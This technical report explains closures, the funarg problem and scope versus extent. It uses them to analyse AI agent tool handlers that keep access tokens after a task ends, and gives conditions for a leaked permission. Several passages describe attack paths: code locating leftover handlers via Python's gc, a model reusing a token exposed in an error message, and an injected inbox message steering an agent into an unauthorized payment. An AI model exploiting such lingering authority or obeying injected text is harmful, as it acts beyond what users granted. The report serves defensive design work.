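# Closures that outlive their scope as a model for permissions an AI agent keeps after its task has ended

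## Tool handlers, credentials and closures

In programming, a closure is a function together with the environment in which it was created. The environment maps each variable name to its current value or storage location. The function can therefore keep using the variables around its definition after the code that set them up has finished. Python, JavaScript and most other widely used languages have closures, and programmers rely on them whenever one function builds another and passes it on for later use.

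An AI agent pairs a language model with ordinary software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's usual parts as one or more models, a memory, and tools, which are functions that read from the outside world or change something in it. Many tools need permission from an outside service. An invoicing system, for instance, requires a key or an access token before a program can read its records. If a tool is a closure and one of the variables it keeps is such a token, its long life becomes a security concern, because the user supplied the token for one task and the closure may still hold it during the next.

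### How an agent calls a tool

A language model cannot run tools itself. The program around it, called the harness, executes its tool calls and keeps its state. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article from April 2026, describes the harness as a loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. The article separates the harness from the session, which is the log of everything that has happened.

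A developer registers the tools before the loop starts. In Anthropic's guide to custom tools, each tool has four parts: a name, a description the model uses to determine when to call it, a schema for the arguments, and a handler function that runs when the model calls the tool. The model receives the first three as text. The handler stays in the application and, with Anthropic's development kit, runs in the same process as the application's other code.

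Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop itself in five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with one or more structured tool calls. Each carries an identifier, the tool's name and the input, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*.
3. The application runs the matching handler.
4. It sends the handler's output back, along with the earlier messages.
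5. The cycle repeats until the model stops for some reason other than a tool call, usually because it has produced an answer.

The model works from the schema and the results and never receives the handler's code. The credential can therefore stay on the application's side, where the handler presents it to the service and returns only the service's answer. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counts credentials among the parts of an agent that persist from one user task to the next, and notes that they often sit in a plain configuration file on the user's device. Keeping them out of the model's input is sensible, since a model that has never received a token cannot repeat it in a message.

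Under this arrangement, the handler needs the token, but the model, which supplies the handler's other arguments, must not supply it. Developers commonly solve this with closures. *How to pass runtime values to tools*, a guide to the popular agent framework LangChain, recommends them when a developer cannot use the framework's own mechanism for passing such values. In *How to use InjectedToolArg in AgentExecutor*, a thread on LangChain's forum, Ming-doan described a tool that needed the user's token to read private data. Several attempts to pass the token in when starting the agent ended in a validation error. Ming-doan finally got the tool working by writing an outer function that took the token as its argument and returned the tool. The program built a new agent, with a new closure, for every request, and Ming-doan worried about the overhead. Keeping the tools for a whole session would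 avoid that overhead, but a session-long registry causes the difficulty in the next example.

### The invoice program

Suppose a user asks an agent to check an invoice. The module `billing` is an imaginary client library for the invoicing service, and its `sign_in` function returns an access token that stays valid all day.

```python
import billing

registry = {}                            # tool name -> handler, kept all session

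def start_task(token):
    def read_invoice(id):
        return billing.get_invoice(id, token)
    registry["read_invoice"] = read_invoice

def run_tool(name, arguments):           # the harness runs this for each tool call
    return registry[name](**arguments)

start_task(billing.sign_in())
run_tool("read_invoice", {"id": 1041})   # part of the invoice task
# The user has an answer. The invoice task is over.
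run_tool("read_invoice", {"id": 2210})   # still returns an invoice
```

A real harness would also send the tool's name, description and schema to the model, and the model's replies would trigger the two calls at the bottom. Neither difference changes what happens to the token. This short program contains an example of each term needed to compare closures with permissions.

| Term | Meaning | In the invoice program |
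|---|---|---|
| Free variable | A variable that a function uses but does not itself define | `token`, inside `read_invoice` |
| Environment | The table that gives each variable name its current value or storage location | The entry that links `token` to the string from `sign_in` |
| Closure | A function together with the environment in which the program created it | `read_invoice` with its entry for `token` |
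| Scope | The part of the program text in which code can use a name | For `token`, the body of `start_task`, including `read_invoice` |
| Extent | The period of running time during which a variable's storage exists | For `id`, a single call of `read_invoice` |
| Credential | Data, such as an API key or access token, that a service accepts as proof of permission | The string that `sign_in` returns |
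| Capability | An unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits its use | A reference to `read_invoice`, if nobody can forge one or look inside the function |
| Authority | The effects a program can in fact cause, directly or through other objects | `run_tool` can read invoices, though its own code never mentions a token |

The table above uses "environment" to mean the stored entries, but the Python documentation's *Execution model* uses it to mean the set of scopes visible to a block. The documentation's *Glossary* distinguishes free variables in general from closure variables, which a function takes from an enclosing function. In `read_invoice`, both `billing` and `token` are free variables, but only `token` is a closure variable. `billing` is a global name in the module, so any other function in the file can also access it.

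A credential, unlike a capability, is data. Anyone who e-mails the string passes on the permission, and the recipient can use it from another machine. A capability passes from one part of a program to another only when code that already holds the reference hands it over. Python makes this distinction less clear, because code that holds `read_invoice` can also read the token inside it with `read_invoice.__closure__[0].cell_contents`. A language built around capabilities would have to forbid that.

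### What exists in memory at each step

Before the call to `start_task`, the registry is an empty dictionary and there is no token. `sign_in` then returns a string, and Python creates a frame for `start_task`. A frame is the working record of one call and normally holds that call's local variables.

CPython, the standard Python implementation, stores `token` differently from an ordinary local variable. It puts a local variable in a cell, a small separate object that can outlive the frame, only if a nested function refers to it. A contributor showed this from the compiled instructions in *Garbage collection of function context when nested function is returned*, a thread on Python's discussion forum. If `start_task` had also loaded a large customer list that `read_invoice` never used, the closure would not have kept that list alive.

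Next the inner `def` line runs and creates a function object that refers to the cell. `start_task` and `read_invoice` share the cell, so if `start_task` later assigned a new value to `token`, `read_invoice` would use that value. The following line adds the function to the registry.

Then `start_task` returns, and its frame disappears. No code outside the function's text can refer to `token` by name. But the string stays in memory, because the registry refers to the function, the function to the cell, and the cell to the string. Python frees memory only when nothing refers to it. If the function had not been added to the registry, nothing would have referred to it after the return, and Python could have freed the function, the cell and (assuming `billing` kept no copy) the token.

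The first tool call creates a frame for `read_invoice`, with `id` set to 1041. The handler reads the token through the cell, the service sends the invoice, and the frame goes away. The harness passes the invoice to the model.

The task ends on the next line, which is a comment, so Python executes nothing there and memory doesn't change. When the second call arrives, the handler reads the same token through the same cell. The request it sends to the invoicing service differs from the first only in the invoice number, so nothing in it shows that it came after the task ended.

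### A task is an event and a scope is a region of text

*Scope and Extent*, a chapter of the manual for the programming language Common Lisp (Steele, 1984), distinguishes scope from extent. Scope is the region of the program's text within which references to something may occur, and extent is the interval of time during which they may occur. Under lexical scoping, which Python's functions also use, a name's position in the text determines which variable it refers to. *Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition* explains that this rule limits where in the text a variable can be referenced but not when, so the variable lasts "as long as the possibility of reference remains". In Algol, by contrast, a procedure's parameters ceased to exist when the procedure finished.

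A task begins when a user wants something and ends when the user has it or gives up. In the invoice program, `start_task` returns almost at once, before the agent has opened a single invoice. The task ends later, perhaps by an hour, and the session ends later still, when somebody closes the program. The token cannot be discarded when `start_task` returns, because the handler that `start_task` built still needs it to do its job. Between the first tool call and the end of the session, nothing in the code marks the moment when the user's reason for granting access ended.

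The agent loop doesn't mark the end of a task either. The model's reply includes a reason for stopping, which may be that it has finished its turn, but the task may still continue. The user might next ask about the previous month's invoice, which most people would regard as part of the same task, or ask for help with a holiday booking, which most people would not. The harness receives another message in both cases.

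Some programming constructs make a resource available only while a particular block of code runs. *Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition*, gives the example of `with-open-file`, which opens a file, runs the code inside the construct, and closes the file when control leaves, whether normally or through an error. A variable may still hold the object that represented the open file, but the object no longer gives access to it. The invoice program has no comparable boundary, because the tool calls happen outside the body of `start_task`, one at a time, whenever the model's replies arrive.

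Security researchers have found the same gap by studying permissions. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for temporary authority that remains exposed after the episode that justified it has ended, and calls the problem temporal. (The paper's "capabilities" are permissions for particular resources and effects that the agent's planner can currently use, whereas those in the table are object references.) In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight production coding agents and found that a user's approvals can carry over from one task or session to the next.

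For both the invoice program and these agents, the question is whether, after the task ends, anything can still cause the effect that the credential permits.

The question is about an effect, here reading an invoice, because whether a string is in memory does not settle whether the permission remains. Whether a surviving handler is a leaked permission depends on further conditions, including whether the service still accepts the token. "Anything" is deliberately broad because the model can reach the handler through `run_tool`, any other code in the process can reach it through the registry, and a person with a copy of the token needs neither the handler nor the agent.

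## The funarg problem and why an escaping function keeps its environment

The handler `read_invoice` still works after `start_task` has returned because Python keeps the variable `token` for it. Early languages did not reliably do this. When a program passed a function to another part of the program or saved it for later, the function's free variables could have the wrong values or none at all. Lisp programmers ran into this around 1960 and called it the funarg problem, short for "functional argument".

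*The FUNARG Problem Explained* (Weizenbaum, 1968) introduces the funarg problem with a mathematical example. Let F(x) produce the function G, where G(y) = x² + y². If P = F(3), then P(4) should be 25. But F has finished by the time the program evaluates P(4), so the system needs a record that x was 3. According to Weizenbaum, the original Lisp already had a solution, but programmers still misunderstood the problem years later, and a faulty fix was published as recently as 1967.

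The funarg problem takes two forms. In the downward case, a program passes a function to other code, which runs it before the call that created the function has ended. In the upward case, the creating call returns the function or stores it somewhere, and the function runs after that call has ended. Agent tool handlers are an example of the upward case, because the code that registers a handler normally finishes before the model calls the tool.

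### Passing a function into a call

Most languages track calls with a stack. Each call adds a frame that holds its variables, and returning removes it. When a program passes a function downward, as an argument to another call, the frame of the call that created the function is still on the stack. Its variables still exist, but the program has to find the right ones.

McCarthy and Wooldridge, in *A Solution of the Functional Arguments Problem in LISP*, gave an example that looks like this in Python:

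```python
def test(x, u):
    if is_atom(x):                   # a single symbol, not a list
        return u()
    return test(x[0], lambda: test(x[1:], u))
```

Suppose the program calls `test(["A", "B"], done)`. The first argument is a list, so this outer call makes an inner call, passing `"A"` and a newly created function. `"A"` is a single symbol, so the inner call runs the new function, which is meant to continue with the rest of the list. Two variables named `x` now exist. The outer one is `["A", "B"]`, which the new function needs, and the inner one is `"A"`. An interpreter that uses the most recent `x` tries to take the rest of `"A"`, but a single symbol has no rest.

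Early Lisp made this mistake. John McCarthy, who designed the language, at first took it for an ordinary bug that his colleague Steve Russell would soon fix. But *The Art of the Interpreter* (Steele and Sussman, 1978) points out that the earliest Lisp had no well-defined notion of a free variable, so nothing in the language determined which `x` was correct.

The LISP 1.5 interpreter, from the early 1960s, kept variables in an association list, a list of name-value pairs with the newest at the front, and looked up a name by searching from the front. The remedy was to mark a function with the word FUNCTION, which made the interpreter turn it into a list of three items: the label FUNARG, the function itself, and the association list as it stood at that moment. When the program later applied the FUNARG, the interpreter searched the saved list instead of the current one. In the example above,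 the saved list has the outer `x` but not the inner one, because the inner call had not started when the list was saved. If the programmer used QUOTE instead, the interpreter saved no list, which made no difference for a function without free variables.

Moses (1970), in *The Function of FUNCTION in LISP*, argued for the name "environment problem" because the problem is which values a function's free variables should have, and passing the function as an argument is only one way it arises. Moses also explained why most Lisp systems of 1970 were less general than LISP 1.5. Even LISP 1.5's own compiler was more restrictive than its interpreter. It stored ordinary variables in private cells on the stack, where other functions could not access them, so a programmer had to declare every variable that a nested function would use from outside.

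### Returning a function from a call

The upward case is harder because the frame with the right variable may no longer exist. Another of Weizenbaum's examples, translated into Python, shows what goes wrong.

```python
def G(x):
    def f(z):
        return z**2 + x
    return f

FA = G(1)
FB = G(2)
FA(3)        # should be 10
FB(3)        # should be 11
```

Imagine a simple machine that keeps all parameters on the stack. It represents a function by the function's code and the address of the frame in which the program created it. The stack starts at address 100, and each frame stores its one parameter in its first position. (The table leaves out everything else in the frame.)

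| Moment | Contents of address 100 | `FA` | `FB` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `G(1)` is running | `x` = 1 | | |
| `G(1)` has returned | 1, free for reuse | code of `f`, frame at 100 | |
| `G(2)` is running | `x` = 2 | code of `f`, frame at 100 | |
| `G(2)` has returned | 2, free for reuse | code of `f`, frame at 100 | code of `f`, frame at 100 |
| `FA(3)` is running | `z` = 3 | code of `f`, frame at 100 | code of `f`, frame at 100 |

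While `FA(3)` runs, the machine finds `z` in the current frame, at address 100. To find `x`, it follows the pointer stored with the function, which also leads to address 100, where the machine has just written 3. The result is 9 + 3 = 12, and `FB(3)` also gives 12. The stored pointer is a dangling reference, which means it points to storage that the program has already given up.

After its frame was gone, the function still ran without an error and used whatever was at the old address. If `x` had been one user's access token, `f` might have sent a later user's token to the service. Discarding a frame early is therefore not a way to withdraw a permission.

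Many languages avoided the upward case by restricting what programs could do. C did not allow nested functions, and Pascal let a program pass them as arguments but not return them. *Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition*, gives the example of `compose`, a function that takes two functions and returns a third that applies one after the other. The returned function still needs both originals. The book says that an equivalent procedure would not necessarily work in typical Algol implementations, or in most dialects of Lisp.

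### Keeping the environment on the heap

The usual solution is to store the variables on the heap, a region of memory from which a program can release records in any order, so a record can outlast the call that created it.

Weizenbaum worked this out with symbol tables, which are lists of names and their values. His first, simpler interpreter creates a new table for each call and gives it one pointer, to the table that was in use before. The interpreter follows this pointer both to continue the search when a name is missing from the current table and to find the table it should go back to when the call ends. These two destinations may be the same for a function that never leaves its creator, but they differ for a returned function, so he gave each table a search pointer and a separate restoration pointer. He also attached to each function a pointer, which he called a knot, to the table in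 which the program had created the function.

With these changes, the example runs as follows:

1. The program starts with a single table, S0. It adds `G` to the table, with a knot to S0.
2. The call `G(1)` creates table S1, in which `x` is 1. Inside this call the program creates `f`, with a knot to S1.
3. `G` returns, and S0 becomes the current table again. `FA` now refers to `f` and its knot, so S1 stays in memory.
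4. The call `G(2)` does the same with a new table, S2, in which `x` is 2. `FB` refers to a second copy of `f`, with a knot to S2.
5. The call `FA(3)` creates S3, in which `z` is 3. Its restoration pointer leads to S0, where the call came from. Its search pointer leads to S1, because the interpreter copies it from the knot.
6. The interpreter finds `z` in S3. It does not find `x` there, continues to S1, and computes 9 + 1 = 10.
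7. The call ends. Nothing points to S3 any more, and it disappears.

`FB(3)` follows the same steps through S2 and gives 11. While `FA(3)` is running, the search paths look like this:

```
            S0: G, FA, FB
           /             \
    S1: x = 1         S2: x = 2
        |
    S3: z = 3
```

A stack cannot represent this arrangement, because S1 and S2 share the parent S0 and both must stay available although neither call is in progress. The tables form a tree, and when a table can be removed no longer depends on calls. As Weizenbaum put it, a structure survives exactly as long as a pointer to it exists somewhere in the system.

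Landin (1964) coined the word "closure" for a function tied to its environment when describing an abstract machine for evaluating expressions. The machine's state has four parts: a stack of intermediate results, an environment, a control list of expressions still to evaluate, and a dump, which holds an earlier state for the machine to return to. Suppose the machine is about to apply a closure c, with environment E′, parameter p and body b, to the value v.

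| Part of the state | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | c, v, then S | empty |
| Environment | E | E′, with p = v added |
| Control | apply, then C | b |
| Dump | D | (S, E, C, D) |

The machine saves the caller's environment E in the dump and evaluates the body in E′, so the body can refer to the caller's variables only if E′ also contains them. Landin noted that closures would not need an environment if functions could not have free variables.

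*SCHEME* (Sussman and Steele, 1975) describes Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, as essentially a "full-funarg LISP", meaning that every function expression evaluates to a closure, whether the program passes it into a call or returns it. The programmer needs no special marker.

The language also had an operation that evaluated an expression uninterruptibly, so no other process could run until the expression had produced its value. If that value was a function, the function remained uninterruptible wherever the program called it later, because uninterruptibility followed the same scoping rules as variables. A programmer who requested exclusive use of the machine in one block could thus pass it to code far outside that block without requesting it again.

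### Dynamic scoping on the same example

Both the search through S1 and the environment E′ implement lexical scoping, which resolves a name by its position in the program text. Under dynamic scoping, the interpreter instead searches the calls in progress, starting with the most recent. O'Reilly's *The FUNARG Problem*, part of a textbook on programming languages, describes dynamic scoping as easier to implement because it only requires searching the call stack. It adds that McCarthy's first Lisp used dynamic scoping by accident.

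In the example above, a dynamically scoped interpreter would look for `x` when the program calls `FA(3)`. Both calls to `G` have ended by then, so it would find no `x` and report an error. If the program had set a global `x` to 100 at the start, `FA(3)` and `FB(3)` would both give 109. Lexical scoping gives 10 and 11 with or without the global `x`.

Dynamic scoping also makes local variable names matter to other people's code. Renaming a variable in a function that calls `FA` could change the result of `FA`. Steele and Sussman concluded that dynamic scoping is unsuitable for building procedural abstractions, which are procedures that others can use without knowing what is inside them.

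Dynamic scoping, though, would limit how long a credential lasts. Common Lisp offers dynamic scoping through "special" variables. *Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition* explains that code anywhere can refer to such a variable, but only while its binding is in effect. If `token` were a special variable, it would expire when `start_task` returned. But every tool call happens after that return, so `read_invoice` would fail on its first call. The harness would have to keep `start_task` running until the task was over, and during that time any function `start_task` called could read the token by name. By contrast, little code can name a lexical variable, but the variable lasts as long as any closure can reach it.

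A language can combine lexical scope with a limited lifetime, as Common Lisp does for exit points. A programmer can name a block of code and use `return-from` to jump out of it from a function nested inside. The block's name has lexical scope, so the jump always refers to the block that surrounds it in the text. But the exit point lasts only until control leaves the block. If the nested function escapes and the program calls it afterwards, the jump causes an error because the exit point it still refers to has expired.

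### How much a closure keeps

A closure must keep the variables that its function uses. Depending on the implementation, it may keep many others as well. The following program uses a token once, to look up the currency of an account, and returns a function that has no further need of it. (`billing` is the imaginary client library from the invoice program.)

```python
def make_formatter(token):
    currency = billing.get_currency(token)
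    def show(amount):
        return f"{amount:.2f} {currency}"
    return show
```

| Design | What `show` keeps | Does `show` keep the token in memory? |
|---|---|---|
| LISP 1.5's FUNARG | Every variable on the association list when the program created `show`, including those of callers | Yes |
| Weizenbaum's knot | All variables of `make_formatter` and of the code around it | Yes |
| One record shared by all nested functions | Every variable that any function nested in `make_formatter` uses | Only if another nested function uses it |
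| McCarthy and Wooldridge's list | The variables that the programmer lists | Only if the programmer lists it |
| CPython's cells | `currency` | No |

A knot leads to a table, whose search pointer leads to the next, and so on up to S0, so a single surviving function preserves the whole chain. A FUNARG can keep even more, because the association list contains the variables of every call in progress. If the function that called `make_formatter` had a token of its own, `show` would keep that token too.

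Shared records can keep a variable in memory after every function that uses it is gone. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, shares records in this way. Suppose `make_formatter` also created a tool handler that used `token`. Both functions would point to one record containing both variables. If the program then discarded the handler and kept only `show`, the token would stay in memory, and a programmer reading `show` would have no reason to expect that.

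McCarthy and Wooldridge wanted to replace what they called the "FUNCTION-FUNARG hack" with an explicit list of the variables whose current values a function needed. The system would evaluate those variables at once and store the results with the function. It would look up all other free variables when the function ran. In the recursive `test` example, the programmer would list `x`. An explicit list shows which values a function keeps, but if the programmer forgets a variable, the function uses a later value without warning.

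Modern compilers can work out which variables a closure must keep, because the function's text shows which ones it uses. Compiler writers call a method of building closures "safe for space" if it does not keep values in memory after the program's last possible use of them. Saving whole environments fails this test, and so does sharing one record among functions that use different variables. The rule is meant to save memory, but a compiler that follows it also leaves fewer old access tokens behind.

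Another choice is whether a closure copies a variable's value or shares the variable itself. *Concepts of Programming Languages*, a university slide deck, shows a closure for a simple parameter that contains the function's code and a copy of the parameter. Java also copies values, so it lets a nested function use an outer local variable only if the program never reassigns it.

Copying variables' values into a closure is not always enough. Weizenbaum considered a function that uses a variable `A`, which has no value to copy when the function is created because the program assigns one only later. He concluded that a closure must record where to find a variable, not its value at that moment. Sussman and Steele gave an example in which two functions must share a counter. Their program creates a semaphore, a counter that processes use to take turns, and returns one function that raises the counter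 and another that lowers it. If each function had its own copy, lowering the counter in one would have no effect on the other.

The choice matters when a program tries to get rid of a token. If several handlers share the variable `token`, code in its scope can overwrite it once, and none of them can read the old value from it again. If each handler has its own copy, overwriting the original variable leaves the copies unchanged.

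### What memory holds and what code can use

A garbage collector, the part of a language system that frees unused memory, starts from the variables currently in use, follows every pointer, and keeps whatever it reaches, even if the program will never use it. If closures keep their whole environments, the collector therefore keeps the token for `show`. But the code of `show` never mentions `token`, so no call to `show` can send the token to the invoicing service, whereas every call to `read_invoice` does. A search of the computer's memory would find a token in both cases, but only `read_invoice` lets its caller read an invoice.

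The difference shrinks if other code can access the saved environment. LISP 1.5 allowed this indirectly, because while a FUNARG ran, the functions it called also looked up their free variables in the saved association list. If `show` called a helper function that referred to `token` as a free variable, the helper would find the saved `token`, even if its author meant a different variable.

Weizenbaum's language also let programs handle environments directly. Its CEVAL operator evaluated an expression and returned the resulting environment as a value, and its CLOSE operator tied any function to an environment the programmer chose. A program with a pointer to an environment that contained a token could write a new function that referred to the token and run it there. Weizenbaum also suggested loading environments from disk files. If a system saved environments to disk too, a token could outlast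 the program that first received it.

Some ways of reading a retained token bypass the language. A debugger can display it, and a crash report that includes the program's memory may contain it. These risks are reasons to avoid keeping tokens unnecessarily, but reading a token in these ways requires different access from an ordinary function call.

A programmer can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a value is out of reach because its name is gone. Near the end of his memo, Weizenbaum defined three functions: TW, which takes a function and returns one that applies it twice; TH, which returns one that applies it three times; and S, which adds one to a number. The program forms TWTH = TW(TH) and then P = TWTH(S), which adds one nine times. It then deletes the names TW, TH, S and TWTH.

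P(1) still gives 10. P has a knot to a table containing a function, which has a knot to a second table, where the adding function is still stored under the name F. The deletion removed four entries from S0 and did not touch the others. Similarly, a harness that deletes a tool's name from its registry removes only one way to reach the handler. Any function that already refers to the handler can still run it, with whatever token the handler kept.

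## When a surviving handler amounts to a leaked permission

A handler that outlives its task is a leaked permission only if it can still cause an effect that nobody has a current reason to allow. It is not a leak if the user still needs it, the service already rejects its token, or no code can call it any more.

### Four conditions

Take one effect, such as reading an invoice. A handler left over from a task is a leaked permission for that effect when all of these conditions hold at the same time:

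1. Retention: the handler can still reach the credential.
2. Invocation: a person or a piece of code can still invoke the handler.
3. Acceptance: the service still accepts the credential for that effect.
4. Lapse: the reason for the grant has ended.

This breakdown is this report's own. Security researchers use similar ideas but divide them differently. Santos-Grueiro, for example, sorts an agent's possible actions into four nested sets: those whose tool is registered, those whose resource the running program can reach, those that the policy allows now or could allow under a later grant, and those that the agent can execute now. Any one of the four conditions above can fail while the other three hold, so they are not nested.

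The second call in the invoice program, for invoice 2210, meets all four conditions if the user has moved on to booking a holiday. `read_invoice` keeps the token in its cell, `run_tool can call it, and the token is valid all day. If any one of these facts were different, there would be no leak.

Suppose `start_task` had also created a function that sets `token` to `None`, and the harness called it at the end of the invoice task. `read_invoice` would still run, but it would have no token to present, so the agent would not retain the permission. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes a similar outcome for object references, where the holder keeps an intermediary that no longer forwards messages to the object.

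If the harness instead deletes the registry entry, and no other code refers to the handler, invocation fails. If the invoicing service cancels the token, the handler sends the same request as before but gets an error, so acceptance fails. If the user's next message is "check 2210 as well", there is no lapse. The contents of memory and the request are then the same as in the leak, but the user wants the call.

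A leak in this sense requires only that an unauthorized effect be possible, so a log with no second call doesn't rule one out. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend that evaluations examine both what an agent did and which unauthorized effects remained possible.

### Authorization decay

It is easy to confuse whether a permission is still accepted with whether it has lapsed, because an expiry date looks like a statement of how long the permission is meant to last. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using the term "authorization decay", which means that authority that was once valid becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. This can happen because the task is complete, the user has changed the instructions, or a document has become more sensitive.

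Expiry dates solve only part of this problem, they argue, since a token may still be unexpired when the task is complete. It may also expire halfway through, so that the system has to obtain permission again without re-establishing what the permission is for. The two conditions can thus come apart in either direction:

| | The reason still holds | The reason has ended |
|---|---|---|
| The service accepts the token | Normal use | A leak, if the handler keeps the token and something can call it |
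| The service refuses the token | An interrupted task | A harmless leftover |

The service usually can't distinguish the cases in the two columns. Many services issue tokens under OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to a user's account on another. An OAuth token carries scopes, which are short labels such as `files.read` and are unrelated to the scope of a variable. Surapani and colleagues point out that these labels don't encode the task's purpose, a limit on the number of calls, or an instruction to expire when the task is complete. They propose that systems consider the task's lifetime, when the user gave approval, and the number of calls so far, along with the token's lifetime.

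Decay can also begin before a task ends. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent with permission to buy one item. The purchase uses up that permission, even if the agent still has to arrange delivery and the shop still accepts its credential. The reason for the effect "buy an item" has ended while the task continues, which is why the four conditions apply to one effect at a time.

Authorization decay is a concept from a narrative review of 89 sources, not a measured rate. Research on the subject is thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. According to the survey, an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and usually no mechanism detects the lapse.

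### Five hard cases

Nothing about the invoice program is in doubt. The following cases are less clear, and each begins after the task that first justified the handler has ended.

| Case | Retention | Invocation | Acceptance | Lapse | Is the handler a leaked permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness has unregistered the handler, but it is still in memory | Yes | Only through another reference | Yes | Yes | Only if some code can still call it |
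| The handler captured an expired access token and a live refresh token | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a refresh | Yes | Yes |
| The user wants the handler kept for a follow-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, until the follow-up is over |
| The model has read the token into its context, and the handler is gone | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, but the token is a disclosed secret |
| A second task legitimately needs the same handler | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the first task only | Only for effects that the second task does not justify |

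If a handler is still in memory after the harness deletes its name from the registry, the next step is to find out what refers to it. A reference from a queue of failed calls awaiting retry would be serious, because the queue exists to call the handler again. It would not be serious if the handler and another dead object referred only to each other, since no running code could reach either of them.

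Python's `gc` module can list the objects that the garbage collector tracks, including functions, so any code running in the process could search that list for the handler and call it. An agent that can run its own Python in the harness's process can therefore probably call a handler that is still in memory. Code in a separate process can't reach the handler this way, because `gc` lists only the objects in its own process.

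Many services issue a short-lived access token together with a refresh token, which a program can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. If a surviving handler keeps both, makes the exchange automatically, and the refresh token is still valid, calls to the handler will succeed even after the access token expires. An auditor who copies the expired token out of the handler and sends it to the service will be refused, and may wrongly conclude that the permission is gone. A test of whether the service still accepts the handler's credentials therefore has to cover every credential the handler can obtain. The simplest way to run it is to call the handler itself, preferably on a harmless record. If the refresh token is held by a separate program that will no longer renew access for this handler, the handler is not a leaked permission.

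A user might tell an agent, "Look again on Friday and tell me whether they've paid." The agent then needs to read the invoice on Friday, perhaps while the user is asleep. Zhang and colleagues note that scheduled agents depend on stored permissions because no user is present to approve each run. The user's request therefore covers keeping the handler until Friday. If the handler is still there on Saturday, it is a leak, even though nothing in the program has changed. A developer might keep it in case it is useful later, but the user never agreed to that.

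A handler can reveal its token by accident, for instance by returning an error message that includes the full text of the failed request. The harness passes the message to the model, and from then on the token is part of the model's context. The model could copy it into a command for a different tool, even after `read_invoice` has been deleted.

Other leftovers in a conversation matter less than a token. In Santos-Grueiro's system, a file's name may stay in the conversation after the agent loses access to the file, but this does no harm because the agent needs a new grant to use the name. A token works without a new grant, so the only remedy is to make the service reject it.

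**A shared handler.** Suppose the user has also asked the agent to prepare a tax return, and both tasks use `read_invoice`. Removing the handler when the invoice task ends would break the tax return. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, study this problem for agents that receive permission from several other agents. They draw a graph G in which each arrow is a delegation, and assume that an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path leads to it from a trusted starting point. If reach(G) is the set of agents with such a path, then withdrawing a delegation e should remove authority from exactly these agents:

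T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without", so T contains the agents that had a valid path before the withdrawal and have none after it. The same rule works for a handler. If the invoice task and the tax task each have an arrow to `read_invoice`, removing the invoice task's arrow leaves the tax task's in place, so T is empty and the handler stays.

When both tasks end together, the program has to delete both arrows before looking for paths. If it tests each arrow separately against the original graph, the other arrow still supports the handler each time, so the program removes nothing. Liu and colleagues also replayed 500 traces from workflows built with the agent framework LangGraph. In 320 cases, their rule left a shared agent enabled because it still had another valid delegation. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation would have disabled that agent.

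The graph determines whether the handler should survive, but not what it should still be able to do. If the tax return needs only last year's invoices but the token opens every invoice, the handler is still a leaked permission for the other years. Giving each task its own handler, with its own narrower token, avoids this problem.

### Four problems that resemble a leaked permission

A memory leak is the case most likely to mislead a programmer, because it can involve the same closures. Shared records like V8's can cause such a leak. Archibald's *Garbage collection and closures* describes a 100-megabyte buffer that stayed in memory even though no function the program could still call used it, and reports the same problem across browsers. A token kept this way wastes memory but, like the one behind `show`, gives no caller access.

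The invoice program's token, by contrast, takes up only a few dozen bytes. No search for wasted memory would flag it, yet it still gives access to every invoice. A programmer also can't rely on the garbage collector to end a permission. JavaScript can run a clean-up function after the collector frees an object, but according to MDN's web development guide *Memory management*, there is no guarantee of when that function will run, or that it will run at all.

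Disclosing a secret gives another party a copy of it, while leaking a handler only lets them use it. *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Damien Miller, 2026) makes this distinction for programs that hold people's keys for logging in to remote computers. (These programs are called agents, but they have no connection with AI.) Such a program signs login requests without handing over the key, so an intruder who gains access to it should not be able to copy the key but may still succeed in "stealing use" of it. Access through a leaked handler ends when the handler stops, whereas the owner of a disclosed token has to cancel it at the service.

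Ambient authority is permission available to all code in a process. Suppose `sign_in` stored the token inside the `billing` module, so that `billing.get_invoice(2210)` worked without a token argument. Every function in the program could then read invoices, even those unrelated to the invoice task. This permission would be too broad even while the task was running, and deleting `read_invoice` afterwards would not narrow it.

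Passing references explicitly solves this problem. Surapani and colleagues describe the object-capability discipline, under which a component can exercise only the authority that comes with a reference it holds. But a component can hold even a narrow reference for too long, so a program with no ambient authority can still leak the permission in `read_invoice`.

A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's permission on behalf of another. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the operating system let it write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file,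 the compiler overwrote the records with that output.

The compiler's permission had not lapsed, since it needed to write to its directory on every run. In Hardy's analysis, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. His solution was to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have the user supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not then have directed output to it.

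An AI agent can become a confused deputy in the middle of a task. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had authorized only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. No permission outlived its task here, so revoking permissions after the task would not have prevented the payment.

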